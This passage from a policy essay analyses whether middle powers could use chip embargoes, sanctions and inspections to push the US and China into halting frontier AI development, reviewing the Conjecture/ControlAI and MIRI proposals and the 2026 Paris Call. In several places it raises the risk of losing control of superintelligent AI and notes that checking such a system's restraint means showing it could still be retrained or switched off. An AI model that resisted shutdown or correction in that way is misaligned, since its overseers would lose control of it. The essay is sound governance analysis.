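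Smaller states could supply some of this information. Chipmakers know how many processors they have shipped, and ASML can account for its EUV machines. But only the American and Chinese governments could let inspectors into data centres on their territory. A coalition could offer them neutral inspectors, whom they might accept more readily than inspectors from a rival.

Some preparation could begin before either power agreed to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries start tracking the location of all AI chips and consider a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. These steps would make a secret project less likely and require much less trust than a halt. They would be less useful if developers learned to train frontier systems on chips spread over many small sites, a possibility that *The Manhattan Trap* also raises.

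### A credible end to the sanctions

When the coalition promises to lift sanctions, it must tell the target exactly what to do and who will judge whether the target has done it. Otherwise, members could add new demands after the target complied. Members could write the terms into their own laws, so that sanctions were lifted automatically once inspectors confirmed a halt.

Lifting a chip embargo to reward compliance would also make it easier for a power to resume the race. If deliveries restarted as soon as it stopped training new models, its stock of chips would grow throughout the halt. The coalition could instead lift tariffs and financial sanctions first, and then supply chips only to data centres that inspectors monitored. Both powers would want equal deliveries, or at least deliveries that preserved the balance between them.

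They would also ask how long the halt would last. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment and found that none set specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether; the treaties mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers who expected the limits to expire could use the time to prepare to race.

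A right to withdraw might make governments more willing to join, but it also lets them leave and resume frontier AI development. Finke suggests four months' notice, so that countries could respond if an outsider began building a large data centre. Under MIRI's proposal, withdrawal would take twelve months, during which the departing country would have to help neutralise its large clusters of chips. The longer period protects the remaining members better, but a government that feared an imminent breakthrough elsewhere might refuse to wait.

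### Opponents of the race at home

A coalition would have potential allies in the United States. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and proposed permanent independent evaluators inside the major companies, shared safety standards and international cooperation (Helsinki Times, *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO*, 2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, backed tighter safety measures. That same week, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that companies were moving too fast towards systems that exceed human abilities (Helsinki Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation*, 2026).

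In the steel and meat-labelling disputes, foreign pressure worked partly because American businesses already wanted the policy gone. AI companies that want a slowdown would be less natural allies for the coalition. They want rules that apply to their competitors, but an embargo would cut off their own chips and income. Amodei's proposals also fall far short of a halt.

Foreign pressure could weaken these critics too. An American who calls for a slowdown is now taking a side in a domestic argument, but if other countries imposed sanctions to force one, opponents could accuse that person of helping foreigners damage the economy. The nationalist backlash that Pape described could be stronger when the sanctions come from allies whom American troops protect.

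Trump's prestige is also involved. He promoted "Super Intelligence" at the UN General Assembly that September, while other leaders pressed for safeguards, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He would find it easier to announce a joint deal with China than to comply with an ultimatum from Europe and Japan. A different president might see this differently, so a coalition that could hold out until an election might have a second chance.

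Chinese opponents would have less opportunity to use foreign pressure, because the Communist Party restricts public criticism and China holds no competitive national elections. Chinese leaders can also describe an embargo as another attempt to keep China weak, and after years of American chip controls, many Chinese people would believe them. Finke considers public support for limits on AI plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that there is little survey data from most other countries.

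The coalition could reduce the backlash by asking for something domestic critics already supported, and by saying publicly that each power would have to stop only if the other did. It might also let the two governments announce the agreement themselves. These measures would take little effort, but they probably wouldn't persuade a president who thought he was winning.

### The risk of war

An embargo can also push its target towards using force, as the oil embargo did with Japan in 1941. Japan could hope to pump oil from captured fields, but a government that captured TSMC's factories would still need Dutch machine parts and Japanese chemicals to run them. If the Netherlands and Japan were in the coalition, China would get few advanced chips by invading Taiwan. But China has other reasons to want Taiwan, and an embargo that weakened American support for the island could make an invasion more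 likely.

The two great powers might also attack each other's projects. The power hurt more by the embargo could fear falling permanently behind, and would have a reason to strike before its position worsened. MIRI expects states to sabotage a rival that tries to reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it. It also warns that states may abandon a halt and join the race if they doubt that sabotage would work. Sanctions that affected both powers equally and came with credible verification would reduce these dangers.

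### The middle-power proposal of late 2025

The plan by Conjecture and ControlAI is the most detailed attempt to start a halt without the great powers. eva b, who summarized it on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence. An earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, calls the usual alternative a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that it wins the race. The superpower would also have to keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war, and the middle power would then depend on its goodwill.

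Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of those countries' AI services. Any country could escape the restrictions by joining a verification system. The proposers suggest using parts of MIRI's draft agreement for this system.

The penalties would rise as a country outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research:

1. tighter export controls
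2. sanctions on particular targets
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

The agreement would define in advance the red lines and the penalty for crossing each one. All members would then act together, which would make their response more predictable and spread any retaliation among them. This addresses the problem of a target negotiating with each member separately, though the target could still concentrate its retaliation on one member.

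Under the proposal, members would go well beyond economic pressure by recognising extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claiming a right to defend themselves against it. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run qualifies. A great power might treat the claim as a threat to bomb its data centres and respond by protecting or hiding them, which would make verification harder.

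The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to join, without provoking a great power while the group was still weak. The proposers hope that each new member would make staying outside more expensive. Eventually one superpower might join to put its rival at a disadvantage, leaving the rival isolated.

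These thresholds are based on GDP and population rather than control of the chip supply chain. The European Union and Japan produce about a fifth of the world's GDP but have only about 7% of its people, so they would also need India or several other populous countries to activate the agreement. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could stop most of the world's AI chip production, but they fall far short of both thresholds, with about 7% of the world's GDP and less than 3% of its people. A group that did meet the thresholds might not include Taiwan or South Korea. A third threshold, based on members' share of chip or memory production, would suit the agreement's purpose better.

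### Objections on timing and defection

One critic objected that if American or Chinese leaders believed superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The earlier example supports this objection. If leaders put their chance of winning at 30% instead of 10%, a power racing alone would value the gamble at 50% of a year's GDP instead of 10%, and sanctions costing 15% could not stop it.

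One of the proposal's authors called the objection reasonable and said it was why the proposal included extreme measures such as the right of self-defence. The author thought heavy economic penalties could still slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously.

This reply means giving up on coercion by sanctions in the case that most worries the proposers. It also relies on a military threat that few smaller states could make credibly. The proposers themselves judged that nuclear-armed middle powers could not reliably use their weapons for this purpose. The red lines would be vague, and a nuclear strike could not be scaled down to answer small violations. They also expected the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years.

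Sanctions have the best chance while superintelligence still looks distant, because American and Chinese leaders then have less to give up, but smaller states also have less reason to make sacrifices then. An accident or a sudden advance might frighten smaller states into acting, but it might also convince American and Chinese leaders that they were close to winning. An accident would help the coalition more if it persuaded those leaders that their own projects were dangerous.

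The same critic argued that the United States could press members one at a time and make early defection attractive. The author proposed very heavy penalties for leaving but thought conviction mattered more, since shallow commitments would be easy to break. Leaders would be much harder to tempt if they believed that even a successful American superintelligence would end their country's independence.

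That belief could hold a coalition together, but Dutch resistance to limits on ASML's sales and the foreign response to Anthropic's cut-off in June suggest few governments hold it. Taiwan would also have to weigh the risk of losing its independence to superintelligence against the threat it already faces from China.

### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues avoid the two-target problem by having both great powers agree to the halt at the start. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could later admit others. The two countries would then persuade others to join and sanction those that refused. Sanctions have a better record when very large economies impose them on smaller ones, as would happen here.

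MIRI suggests rewarding other countries for joining too, with access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses and technical help for poorer members. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could not sell their AI services to members. If these measures failed, the agreement would recognise a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

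This plan does not explain how Washington and Beijing would come to want a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and hurt industry and financial markets. The middle-power proposal is meant to create that will through outside pressure. The two plans are compatible, because a coalition could demand that both powers join an agreement like MIRI's.

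Sanctions could interfere with negotiations between the United States and China. If the two governments were already negotiating, an embargo might strengthen officials who called the talks a trap, or delay the talks while each side assessed its losses. In that case, smaller states might contribute more by preparing inspections and chip records. If neither government was willing to negotiate, the coalition would have less to lose by applying pressure.

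### Using leverage for access instead

Many advisers think middle powers should use their position in the supply chain to secure a share of AI's benefits. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends national strategies for influencing, developing and using AI. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea against treating their supplies of lithography machines, memory and materials as "instruments of pressure", because that would invite a confrontation.

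Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that middle powers should help the United States compete with China only if they get access to frontier AI comparable to what American companies and armed forces have. If the United States refused, he says, they should be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today.

Davidson's strategy uses the rivalry between the great powers to give smaller states leverage, because each power fears losing suppliers to the other. A coalition that wanted a halt could not threaten to supply the rival instead, because it would have to withhold supplies from both powers. Any member that offered to sell to one of them would undermine the embargo.

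Davidson's demand would also require the United States to give up less. American companies would gain customers and the government would keep its AI projects, but a guaranteed supply of chips and a larger market would help those projects grow. Davidson does think middle powers should demand a pause if the United States appears to be heading for total dominance. He expects that Washington might refuse, since a pause would mean giving up a lot if the risk of losing control of AI is low, and he regards a pause as only temporary.

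Davidson would therefore add a demand that any American superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or violate their sovereignty. This would be extremely hard to verify, because inspectors would have to establish that nobody could retrain the system, switch it off or defeat it with another AI. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He also warns that middle powers will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead.

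Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, would rather see American allies make themselves hard to replace. In an interview with Tom Reed in June 2026, he said they should specialise in what the AI supply chain will keep needing, such as advanced manufacturing, while the United States builds the models. He presented this as a way to create some mutual dependence without breaking up the alliance.

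Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, using roughly three million advanced Nvidia chips. He thought it probably would not happen. Besides the cost, the project would need American chips and coding agents, and Washington could respond with tariffs or by withholding intelligence and help for Ukraine. He knew of no clever AI policy that would solve this problem and thought the allies would need more strategic power in general. A coalition that imposed an AI embargo would face the same threats, and Washington would have much more reason to carry them out. If the allied project succeeded, there would also be another frontier developer to stop.

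### What governments have agreed so far

By December 2026, governments were asking for tests and information rather than a halt. In September, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a call for control of frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that France, Britain, India, the United States and China were missing at the launch, but cautioned that a country could agree with the principle without having signed.

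Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, responded to that week's UN speeches. He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

On 9 November several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, which France organised. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* listed six states and ten companies and said others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

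The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive findings. They also agreed to share warnings about serious incidents and to give whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. These mechanisms could help enforce a halt if governments ever ordered one.

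But the Paris Call sets no common risk limits, does not say what test result would oblige a developer to stop training or cancel a release, and contains no penalties. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. The text also describes AI as a driver of economic, scientific and social progress and aims to make wider adoption safe, so even full compliance would not end frontier development.

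The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could together cut off nearly all new leading-edge AI chips. Only the Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris Call. Japan signed just the Paris Call, and Taiwan and South Korea are not on that call's published list of signatories. The lowest step of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan is tighter export controls on countries that continue dangerous AI research, and neither call commits its signatories even to that.
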